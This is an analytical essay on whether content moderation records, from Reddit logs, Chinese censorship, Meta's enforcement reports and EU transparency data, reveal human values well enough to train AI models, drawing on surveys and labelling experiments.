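Even with real approvals in the training data, the classifiers reached only 66%. They were basic models and were given each comment without the surrounding conversation, which a moderator could normally read. Researchers have since trained stronger models on Reddit removals.

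Because few outsiders can access records of approved comments, Samory tested five ways of choosing never-reviewed comments to stand in for them. The two best methods chose comments with the worst user scores and comments closest in meaning to removed ones. They raised the share of approved comments that classifiers recognised from 46% to 54% and 53% respectively, and overall accuracy from 58% to 59%. Choosing the most toxic never-reviewed comments worked worst, perhaps because many of them were violations that moderators had missed. Even the best methods only moved the classifiers from slightly below chance to slightly above it on approved comments, so they don't replace the approvals themselves.

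The 49 subreddits publish their logs to prevent censorship, so they may approve heated comments that others would remove. The gap between approved and never-reviewed comments could therefore be smaller elsewhere. But the gap arises because moderators mainly review suspicious posts, and wherever they do that, the posts they never review are a poor guide to what they would approve.

### Disputed cases

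An explicit approval or removal is a better label than no decision, but moderators often contradict each other. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, 13.5% of the actions were in disputed cases, including those in which a person overruled a bot. Of those actions, 46% were in cases that involved at least one bot.

In a typical dispute between a bot and a person, the bot removes a comment and the person restores it. In cases where a bot acted first and a person last, a person approved the comment directly after the bot removed it 93% of the time. Many bots match keywords. One removed a self-described "europoor" user's comment about body fat because "europoor" triggered a racism filter. Another removed a comment under a ban on transgender topics because it found "tren" inside "entrenched".

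Alipour and colleagues describe this as overmoderation by bots. A case counts as disputed only if somebody contradicted an earlier action, so the 93% is not the bots' error rate. In political subreddits, filters removed harmless comments for containing the word "idiot", and human moderators rarely intervened. Uncorrected mistakes like these count as undisputed removals, so a developer who kept only undisputed cases would train on them.

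It is also unclear what share of disputes the bots cause. Alipour and colleagues report that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a person. The 46% figure counts actions rather than sequences, but the two are still hard to reconcile. For both to be true of the same cases, disputes among humans alone would have to average more than 27 actions each.

When two human moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. The same pattern would appear if senior moderators simply got their way, and the logs don't show who was right.

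Disputes are most common over rules that depend on intent or context. Trolling makes up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit go to another to sway its discussions, also make up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones. Spam and formatting cause few disputes. Dropping disputed cases, as Samory did, therefore leaves a dataset with a larger share of formatting and spam cases and a smaller share of cases where people's values are most likely to differ.

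Alipour and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict how cases ended. They gave six models, including Llama 70B, Gemini Flash and GPT-5 Mini, a comment along with the subreddit's description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove it. The test set contained 24,000 cases, half of them disputed, and the last action in the log counted as the correct answer. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when the two outcomes are equally common.

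The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.59 on disputes involving a bot. On disputes among humans it scored about 0.51, hardly better than guessing. It did just as badly on undisputed cases involving a bot, possibly because bots often act on information that isn't in the text, such as account age.

Alipour and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder to judge and that working on better models is unpromising. They measured difficulty by how much a comment's text helps a model such as BERT, an early language model, predict the outcome. The six models they tested didn't see the surrounding conversation and were well behind the best ones available in late 2026. And where two moderators disagreed and the second prevailed, a model that gave the first moderator's answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake,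 because the answer treated as correct may only record who acted last.

All 24 subreddits had opted in to publishing their logs, and many are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy, r/socialism and r/moderatepolitics. Disputes may be less common in subreddits about less contentious topics, such as houseplants. Chandrasekharan and Samory both excluded subreddits that were not mainly in English, so their results may not apply to other languages.

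### What removals revealed about Chinese censors

Reddit's moderators usually belong to the communities they moderate, so their removals plausibly reflect something the members share. There is less reason to expect this of government censorship. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, used removals to infer what the Chinese government wanted. Like Chandrasekharan and colleagues, they saved posts early and later checked whether each was still there. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them. Censors removed about 13% of the posts, mostly within a day.

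King and colleagues compared the common view that censors aimed to suppress criticism of the state with another explanation, that they aimed to stop people from acting together outside the government's control. The researchers found 87 surges of discussion across 85 topics and linked each to an event. If the first explanation were right, censors would remove critical posts more often than supportive ones. If the second were right, removal would depend on the event a post discussed, regardless of whether the post criticized or supported the state.

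The results strongly favoured the second explanation. In discussions of the dissident Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in Fuzhou, censors removed about 80% of posts, whether critical or supportive of the state. In discussions of the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices, they removed about 10% of both kinds. They left up a post that called a city government shameless and greedy, but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's record on housing demolition. They also removed many posts about a false rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but it had set off a rush to buy salt.

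A model that learned "Chinese values" from these removals would get some of them backwards. On one local website, censors removed every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom even the central government backed. The posts are evidence that people approved of Chen's work, and their removal shows only that the censors didn't want people to rally around it.

The posts that stayed up are more informative in the Chinese data than on Reddit. Censors were so thorough that when discussion of a protest surged, the surviving posts were mostly about something else. King and colleagues could therefore infer that censors had deliberately left harsh criticism of the government alone. A surviving insult on Reddit doesn't support the same inference, because moderators there removed one violating comment in twenty. The Chinese data still omit posts that software blocked before publication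 and posts that people were too frightened to write. They also describe censorship in 2011, and practice may have changed since.

Chinese censors did consistently remove criticism of the censors themselves. Similarly, one of Chandrasekharan and colleagues' eight macro norms for Reddit is against abusing and criticising moderators. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reports that in 16% of the subreddits in its dataset, moderators removed more than 90% of comments containing the word "mod". Its classifiers flagged even neutral mentions of moderators in chatbot-written test comments, although the artificial wording may have contributed. In Samory's subreddits, by contrast, complaints about moderators were a common topic among approved comments, as one might expect from communities that publish their logs.

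Moderators have a personal interest in removing criticism of themselves, even though members of a subreddit may well agree that nobody should abuse its volunteer moderators. A member who objects to such a removal is likely to mention the mods in a comment.

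## What platforms report about their own rules, accuracy and automation

The companies that run the largest social networks publish statistics on their own moderation, but outsiders can check few of them. Taken at face value, these figures show that the labels in an enforcement record follow the company's policy and change when it does.

In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Very few removed content because someone had reported it as illegal. Training a model on those decisions would therefore teach it company rules.

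The 99% figure understates the role of the law, because platforms often cite their own rules when they remove illegal content. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that when content breaks both the law and their rules, LinkedIn and Pinterest report only the rule violation. Snapchat and TikTok say they base every action they initiate on their terms. Only Snapchat systematically flagged the overlap, and 28.9% of its actions under its terms also involved illegal content. A model trained on the stated grounds would therefore have trouble distinguishing illegal content from content that only breaks a platform's rules.

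Meta lets some users erase a first minor violation by completing a short course, and nearly half of those who responded said they "didn't know the rule", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Users who want a violation erased have a reason to claim ignorance, so the true share may be lower. But on Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm only if enough people know it, and even a lower figure is a reason to doubt that some of Meta's rules are social norms.

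### What Meta counts as a correct removal

Meta estimates precision by rechecking a sample of the posts it acted on, according to its *Precision* (2025). People label each sampled item as violating or not violating Meta's policies. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta reports the result as a range with 95% confidence. The labellers can make mistakes, and the sample covers most but not all types of enforcement.

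Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. So roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong under Meta's own rules. The labellers don't consider whether users would object to the posts that were correctly removed.

Meta published its first global precision figures for the third quarter of 2025, when more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also puts the error rate at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That rate is much lower because it counts all content, and Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items on the two platforms. Precision matters more to a developer who wants to use removals as labels. Nightingale, writing for The Post Millennial, puts wrongful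 removals that quarter at over 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. By those counts, labeling every removal as "violating" would have produced more than 52 million wrong labels.

Some of these mistakes come from software bugs rather than anyone's judgement. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period. Unless Meta restored or marked those posts, their removals look like any others in the data.

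Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* presents precision as an aggregate across policies, which can also hide large differences between them. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook took down 366 million pieces of spam and acted on 3.4 million items for hateful conduct, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. If both count towards the aggregate, half of the hateful-conduct actions could be wrong and overall precision would drop by less than half a percentage point. Yet somebody who wants to teach a model values presumably cares much more about the hateful-conduct actions than about spam.

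### The rule change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. This is close to a natural experiment, because the rules changed overnight while users' opinions presumably stayed the same.

Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, compared Meta's old and new hate speech rules for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. The new rules no longer prohibit users from calling women household objects, calling a transgender person "it", comparing people to filth or disease because of a characteristic such as race, or calling for the expulsion of certain groups. They also expressly permit users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and to argue for gender-based limits on military, police and teaching jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that other slurs,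 blackface and Holocaust denial were still prohibited.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a claim about social norms when he said the old restrictions on topics like immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". If he was right, a model trained on the earlier removals would have learned rules that most people had stopped accepting or had never accepted, but if he was wrong, the later records would be misleading instead. The digital-rights group EFF doubted that Meta was applying a general standard, because the loosened rules so heavily favored anti-LGBTQ+ speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, welcomed the changes as a way to win back users who thought moderation was biased. The removal data can't be used to determine which view is right.

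Facebook took 3.4 million actions for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. But spam removals also halved, from 730 million to 366 million, and the new hate speech rules don't cover spam. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) compares removals in the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, counting only those that qualify for a notice to the user, which leaves out much of the spam. These removals fell from 1.1 billion to 790 million on Facebook but rose from 161 million to 169 million on Instagram, which had the same new hate speech rules.

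The experiment is hard to interpret because Meta changed its enforcement at the same time as its rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company kept searching for illegal and severe content but relied more on user reports for lesser violations. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence threshold at which others remove posts, and sometimes required several reviews. It also began replacing outside fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. A bug also reduced Facebook's removals for organised hate. Any of these could have lowered removals even if the rules had stayed the same.

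Comparing countries could separate some of these effects. The hate speech rules changed worldwide at once, while other major changes affected only US users at first, according to *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. A fall in hateful-conduct removals outside the United States would then mostly reflect the new rules, and any extra fall inside it would mostly reflect the new enforcement. This comparison would require removal counts by country and policy, but the headline figures combine all countries.

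Meta's main evidence of success was that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. By August it put the reduction at more than 75%. But a platform can make fewer mistakes without becoming more accurate. Suppose it removes 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly. If it then removes 50 posts and gets the same share wrong, it makes 7.5 mistakes on average, half as many, but its precision is still 85%. The digital-rights group SMEX made a similar objection, that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations. Engadget noted that Meta hadn't explained how it calculated the figure.

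Precision may have improved less. Meta estimated that, excluding large spam attacks, one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Nine months later, it was still getting about one in ten wrong. Precision could have risen by ten percentage points or hardly at all, because the first estimate is very rough and the two may differ considerably in what they cover.

The new rules also changed what counts as a mistake. If Meta had removed a post on 6 January for calling gay people mentally ill, its labellers would have counted the removal as correct, but they would have counted the same removal two days later as an error.

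### What happened to prevalence

Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation, including hateful conduct, in the first quarter of 2025. The exceptions were bullying and harassment on Facebook, which rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of content views, and violent and graphic content, which rose to about 0.09%.

For hateful conduct, that is weak evidence that users saw no more abuse than before, because Meta measures prevalence against its current rules. For example, 10 in every 10,000 views might be of posts that break the old rules. If Meta then permits the kind of post responsible for 4 of those views, and views of that kind double to 8, the official figure still falls from 0.10% to 0.06%. Under the old rules, it would have risen to 0.14%.

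Prevalence is hard to interpret even when a rule stays much the same. The table shows the prevalence figures Meta has published for violent and graphic content on Facebook, with the company's explanation of each change.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
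| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes to reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The published figure roughly tripled in eighteen months. Meta attributed the change partly to what users posted, partly to enforcement and partly to the people doing the measuring. In August 2025, it admitted that its efforts to reduce mistakes had let more violent content through and said it had taken steps to limit the increase. Meta did not attribute any of the change to users becoming more tolerant of gore.

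### What a model would learn from each year's records

Suppose a developer trains one moderation classifier on Facebook's US records from 2024 and another on those from 2025, and treats every post that stayed up as acceptable. The posts below are invented, but the differences between the years follow from the changes Meta described.

| Post | 2024 | 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that gay people are mentally ill | Removed | Left up | The rule |
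| A cruel joke about a colleague's weight | Removed after automatic detection | Left up unless someone reports it | How hard Meta looks |
| A harmless joke that an unreliable system misread | Removed | Left up | The detection system |

The 2024 classifier learns to label all three posts unacceptable, and the 2025 classifier learns to label them acceptable. For the claim about gay people, both labels match Meta's policy in their year. The 2025 label for the cruel joke is wrong even by Meta's policy, because bullying was still against the rules. The 2025 label for the harmless joke corrects an old mistake. The developer can't distinguish these cases using only the removals, and all three labels could have changed without anyone changing their opinion of the posts.

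Combining the two years makes things worse, because a well-calibrated classifier trained on equal numbers of posts like the first from each year will give such a post about a 50% chance of violating the policy, which is wrong for both years. The developer could avoid this by giving the classifier the date or, better still, the policy text, as Liu and colleagues did with Meta's enforcement tasks. The classifier can then learn to apply whichever policy it is given. This is useful for moderation, but it leaves the choice of values to whoever writes the policy.

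### Pressures on the rules

National laws also affect what platforms restrict. In the first half of 2024, Meta restricted 148 million items on Facebook and Instagram because they broke a country's law but not Meta's own rules. In the second half it restricted 84.6 million, over 84 million of them gambling content in Indonesia, where the law obliges Meta to block it at scale. By the second half of 2025 the worldwide total had fallen to about 27 million, which Meta attributed to fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia. Anyone who treated these restrictions as a record of human values would mistake the effects of Indonesian law and automatic blocking for a worldwide disapproval of gambling that exceeded all others and then fell sharply.

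Direct orders are much rarer in Europe. In a DSA report on Facebook, Meta (2025) counted 1,965 orders from EU authorities to act against illegal content, including 407 about fraud and scams and 391 about hateful conduct. This count excludes official requests that Meta handles under its own rules, and its published figures don't distinguish the resulting removals from ones that began with a user report. The 99% of decisions that enforce a platform's terms therefore probably include some that governments influenced. The law also limits how far a platform can change its rules. Schneider notes that several kinds of speech Meta newly permitted are illegal in most European countries, and that Meta added a link to its legal removal form for European users.

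Political pressure is harder to document. Fortune reported that Zuckerberg named recent elections as a catalyst for the new rules, and quoted a critic who called the rules "a tactic to earn favor". The rules and the removals would be the same whether Zuckerberg sincerely believed that public opinion had shifted or wanted to please politicians.

Advertising gives platforms a reason to remove abuse, because companies don't want their brands next to it, but platforms also earn money from advertisements they ought to reject. Reuters reported that Meta had told the team enforcing its advertising rules in China to "pause" its work, according to Reportify's *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*. Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, said Reuters was misrepresenting the facts, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by well over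 half in 15 months. If the pause happened, the advertisements that ran during it would look acceptable in the records even if nobody had judged them acceptable.

Cost affects who reviews posts and how many they review. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year by replacing human reviewers with language models, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (*Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, 2026).

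### The first harmonised reports in Europe

The DSA requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and since July 2025 they have had to collect the data for these reports in a common format. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci examined the first reports in this format, which eight large social media platforms produced for the second half of 2025. They compared the reports with the 630 million statements of reasons that the same platforms sent to the public database, which in principle describe the same decisions.

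The table gives the precision and recall each platform reported for its automated systems. The last two columns count the actions each platform took on its own initiative, without a formal notice, for breaches of its terms.

| Platform | Precision | Recall | Actions in database (millions) | Actions in report (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.96 | 0.52 | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 0.97 | 0.73 | 53.09 | 55.92 |
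| LinkedIn | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Pinterest | 0.96 | 0.93 | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| Snapchat | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| TikTok | 0.976 | 0.938 | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| X | 0.998 | 0.987 | none | 20.87 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.86 | 0.0015 | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.96 | 0.9996 | 48.98 | 48.25 |

Facebook also reported an accuracy of 1.00, meaning that practically all of its systems' classifications were right, although by its own figures they missed nearly half of all violations. Accuracy can be this high because violations are rare. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, a system that catches 520 of them and wrongly flags 22 others makes 502 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.95%. A system that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. Accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging a moderation system, and recall, the share of violations caught, is much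 more informative.

If Facebook's recall of 0.52 is right, its automated systems missed almost as many violating posts as they caught, though user reports will have led to the removal of some of the missed posts.

YouTube's recall for user content is much stranger. Taken literally, it means YouTube's systems catch about one violation in 670. Combined with YouTube's reported accuracy of 0.9892, it implies that about 1.1% of the items assessed broke the rules. Yet YouTube reported almost perfect recall for advertisements. The gap probably has more to do with how the company calculated the figures than with how well its systems work.

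A recall figure depends on where the company looks for the violations it missed. If it looks only among posts that someone has already flagged, it will find fewer of them than if it samples everything on the platform, and its recall will look higher. Facebook's recall of 0.52 might therefore be lower than X's 0.987 because Facebook searched more thoroughly, not because it moderated worse. Trujillo and colleagues didn't check the platforms' calculations, but they found that platforms interpreted several other reporting duties differently. Several platforms also failed to provide the legally required breakdown of accuracy by language.

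Facebook's precision of 0.96 here is not directly comparable with Meta's global figure of 91%. The European figure covers automated systems in the EU in the second half of 2025, while the global one is from mid-2026 and covers decisions by both automated systems and human reviewers worldwide. The difference therefore doesn't show that Meta moderates better in Europe or that its accuracy has since declined. For the third quarter of 2025, which falls within the European reporting period, the global figure for Instagram was only a little above 87%, compared with 0.97 in the European report. That doesn't show that Meta's systems are more accurate than its reviewers either, because the countries, the languages and probably the kinds of posts differ too.

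The database has more basic problems. YouTube reported about 30 million own-initiative actions on user content, but only 170,000 appear in the database. For actions that follow notices from the public, the database count can be higher than the platform's. Snapchat sent the database 1.76 million statements about such actions but counted 2,961 in its report. X sends statements only about illegal content, and almost all of them describe the content as synthetic media. X also says it decided nearly every case without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automation but have marked no statements in the database as fully automated.

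The number of statements a platform submits to the database is a poor measure of how strict it is. Pinterest submitted about two statements per monthly user and X about one for every 300 users, which would make Pinterest seem almost 600 times as strict. Trujillo and colleagues gave X's database entries the lowest possible score for quality but rated its transparency report among the best, and they suspect that separate teams produce the two. A developer would want the individual entries for training, but these are generally less reliable than the transparency reports.

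### Language models as reviewers

Meta increasingly uses language models instead of people to decide whether posts break its rules. In early 2025, it was testing language models trained on those rules, and was already using some language models to remove posts from review queues when the posts were very likely harmless. By June 2026, language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta aimed to reach at least 90% automation for some types of violation by the end of the year. This plan is more modest than the headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) suggests. Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social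 Media Today.

Meta says that in its latest tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. That improvement would still leave errors in the labels. If 10% of removals were wrong before, 8.7% would be wrong afterwards. In its statement, Meta doesn't explain how it decided what counted as a mistake, though it presumably used its own policy as the standard again.

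*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told The Guardian the models often miss nuance and take down posts they shouldn't, particularly in languages other than English. Some teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. One employee called the change "a mess". Meta rejected the criticism, citing its test results and users' right to appeal.

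The employees and the company could both be right, since the company's average doesn't rule out serious failures on particular kinds of post. A few employees' accounts, though, can't establish an error rate. When Meta (2026) announced the wider use of these systems, most of its examples were about deception: scams that steal login details, accounts that impersonate celebrities, and a fake site posing as a sporting goods shop. Whether a joke about immigrants is hateful depends much more on context and people's values than whether an account belongs to the celebrity it names, which is a question of fact. The models could therefore be worse at judging such jokes while still improving the average.

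Even accurate models make the records less useful for learning values. Human reviewers follow the policy too, but they sometimes know that a word is affectionate in one town and insulting in the next, and their labels reflect that knowledge. A model trained on Meta's rules may have learned some of this from its other training data, but its label is still an AI system's interpretation of a policy. A developer could get such an interpretation by giving the policy's text to a language model directly, without collecting millions of removals.

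The posts that people review will also become less typical. Meta says people will keep making the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Models dismiss posts that look harmless before anyone reviews them, so the logs will contain fewer human approvals. Samory's experiments suggest that these approvals are the most useful labels for teaching a classifier to separate what moderators allow from what they remove.

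Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, where it previously relied on people to label the samples. This could make the measurements cheaper and more consistent. But if the model that enforces a rule and the model that measures violations both miss the same coded insult, the insult will stay up and won't be counted in the prevalence figure.

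## Surveys and labelling experiments that compare rules with public judgement

Researchers can test whether members of a community agree with its moderators by showing both groups the same posts. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) did this on a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The researchers had approached the moderators of 20 large subreddits, and only those of r/ChangeMyView agreed to the whole study, which required access to private logs. These moderators publish detailed guidelines and explain most removals in public, so agreement with users is probably higher there than in many other communities.

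The subreddit has five rules for comments. Direct replies must challenge some part of the poster's view, and all comments must add something to the discussion without being rude or accusing anyone of bad faith. The remaining rule governs "deltas", the points users award to someone who has changed their mind. In spring 2022, 798 users completed a survey about comments that other users had reported the year before. Each looked at a handful of comments and said, for each one, what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the actual moderators would do. Later they rated the rules.

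Users liked the rules, giving them average scores between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5, but often disagreed with how moderators applied them. Depending on the rule, the correlation between users' opinions of a comment and moderators' decisions about it ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Users' judgements matched moderators' decisions least well for the rule that replies must challenge the poster, even though users gave that rule one of the two highest scores, 4.5. Moderators removed 80% of the comments reported under it. Users predicted that moderators would remove 39%, and wanted slightly fewer removed. Two users rated each comment, and both wanted removal for only 32 of 244. A developer who took these removals as evidence of what members find unacceptable would be wrong more than half the time.

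Some of the mismatch comes from inconsistent moderation. In a pilot survey, four moderators judged 134 past comments, mostly ones they hadn't handled before. They disagreed with each other about 15% of the time and with the original decision 26% of the time. Users disagreed with the original decisions on these comments 30% of the time, only slightly more often than the moderators did. The pilot was small, and the researchers deliberately included comments with unusual histories. Inconsistency can't easily explain why users wanted so many fewer removals.

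Users may have thought that a comment broke a rule but didn't deserve removal. When they judged the same comments again after seeing the rules, they said a rule applied far more often than they had said a comment should be removed. For most rules, this brought their rate closer to the moderators' removal rate. The match was closest for the rule on deltas, for which moderators tend to give a warning first. But few users wrote in a milder penalty when they had the chance, and seeing the rules barely improved the correlation between their judgements and moderators' decisions. The rules probably leave a lot of room for interpretation.

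Users' predictions of what moderators would do also correlated strongly with their own opinions (0.89). Users seem to have had little other evidence to draw on. Because Reddit hides removed comments, members can't learn from each other's punishments as the agents in the berry game do. They knew the rules fairly well, though, identifying real rules 82% of the time and choosing decoys 30% of the time.

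These results probably understate overall agreement, because somebody had reported every comment in the main sample. Users and moderators might agree almost completely about ordinary comments and obvious spam. Fewer than 10% of the users who received a survey link completed it. These respondents comment less than the average member and have had fewer comments removed, although adjusting for this hardly changed the results. Some may also have given a gut reaction where a moderator would have thought harder.

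The survey asked users about their own opinions and about moderators, but a social norm also depends on what members expect of each other. The two users who rated a comment flatly disagreed about removing it 30% of the time, so moderators may have no shared judgement to follow on many reported comments.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Whether labels reveal people's values depends on what the labellers were asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In descriptive labelling, labellers give their own judgement, and the results resemble a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, labellers set their opinions aside and apply the one view set out in the guidelines.

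The researchers divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group judged by their personal feelings. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question with only a short definition. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

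| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The guidelines produced the second group's agreement, since the researchers assigned people at random and nothing suggests that this group had more similar values than the others. High agreement among a company's reviewers may likewise show only that they have clear rules and good training.

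Enforcement records are prescriptive, at least by design. Röttger and colleagues use social media companies as their example of organisations that need prescriptive labels, because a moderation classifier has to apply the company's policy consistently. These labels are a poor way to learn what people believe.

The third group, who had only a short definition, disagreed with one another roughly as much as people giving personal opinions, and over much the same posts, so they were probably falling back on their own views. A volunteer moderator enforcing a brief rule such as "don't be rude" may do the same. The log would then list a rule, but the decision would largely reflect that moderator's opinion rather than a consistent policy or the views of the community.

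A proper survey of opinion needs many people to judge each post. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs requires dozens or even hundreds of labellers per item. They mention one study that collected judgements from 641 people, but on only 15 examples. Moderation logs, by contrast, cover millions of posts but usually record only one decision on each.

### Having a feature and breaking a rule

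Even when people are considering the same rule, their labels depend on the question they are asked. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with an invented dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal or obscene language in a comment. The paper's coauthors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who proposed that AI systems learn from what communities punish.

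One group of participants said whether each of the three features was present in an item, without seeing the rule. If a participant found any of them, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Another group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. In each of the four settings, 20 people from each group labelled 2,000 images or pieces of text.

People were less likely to say that an item broke the rule than to report a feature that the rule prohibited, although the two methods should logically give the same answer. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments. Telling the first group what the labels were for didn't remove the difference, and for comments it raised the share with significantly different answers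 to about 10%.

Counting any one of three features as a violation may inflate the gap, because a single careless "yes" is enough, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For 11 of the 12 features, fewer people reported the feature when they were judging a violation, though that may be partly because they ticked features to justify a verdict they had already given. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. For example, someone might call a medium-sized dog "large" when nobody would be harmed, but hesitate to rule that it breaks the building's code because the owner might lose their home.

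The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements of violations. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often found violations where people saw none. Accuracy fell as much as it did when 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted, or when 50% to 95% of the training data was discarded. For comments, training on direct judgements improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model. The results for comments varied a lot between training runs, however.

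The gap was smallest for comments, the only setting that resembles content moderation. The participants were also paid crowd workers applying invented rules. Real moderators might show a larger gap because their decisions affect real people, or a smaller one because they make hundreds of decisions a day.

On this account, a human moderator's decision is a better label than a detector's output, because the moderator at least judges whether the post breaks the rule. A keyword filter, like those that removed harmless comments containing "idiot", only checks whether a word appears. A model trained on a log that mixes both kinds of label will be harsher than the human moderators were.

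Koshy and colleagues' results suggest another gap, between judging that a comment breaks a rule and wanting it removed. If both gaps are general, many posts have a prohibited feature, people judge that fewer of them break the rule, and they want a moderator to remove fewer still. A label of "violating" could mean any of the three.

### What people want platforms to remove

Surveys of the wider public find that support for removal depends heavily on what a post says and whom it attacks. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) showed US adults posts that were invented but modelled on real ones. A post might be merely critical, or it might be uncivil, intolerant or violent. The violent version threatened to punch the target in the face. Participants chose whether the platform should do nothing, add a warning label, show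 the post to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account.

The first study had 5,130 participants and used posts that targeted LGBTQ people, billionaires or a pickup driver with Christian bumper stickers. Compared with a critical post, an uncivil or intolerant post raised support for taking some action by about 19 percentage points, and a threatening post raised it by 42. Only about 11% of participants wanted to remove an uncivil or intolerant post about LGBTQ people. When the post threatened LGBTQ people, nearly 25% wanted it removed and another 27% wanted the account suspended.

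When the same threat targeted the Christian driver, about 8% of participants wanted it removed and 6% wanted a suspension. Pradel and colleagues point out that such threats fully violate the rules of popular platforms, which apply whoever the target is. So if a platform enforced its rules perfectly, its takedowns would match the wishes of about one in seven participants when the target was the Christian driver, and about half in the other case. Platforms have good reasons to treat both threats alike, and many people would presumably agree in principle. But someone who used the takedowns to learn how the public judges individual posts would miss this large difference.

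A second study, with 3,734 participants, used Democrats and Republicans as targets and again found limited demand for moderation except against threats. Participants recruited online leaned Democratic, and Democrats were more likely to want moderation, so a balanced sample would probably have supported it even less.

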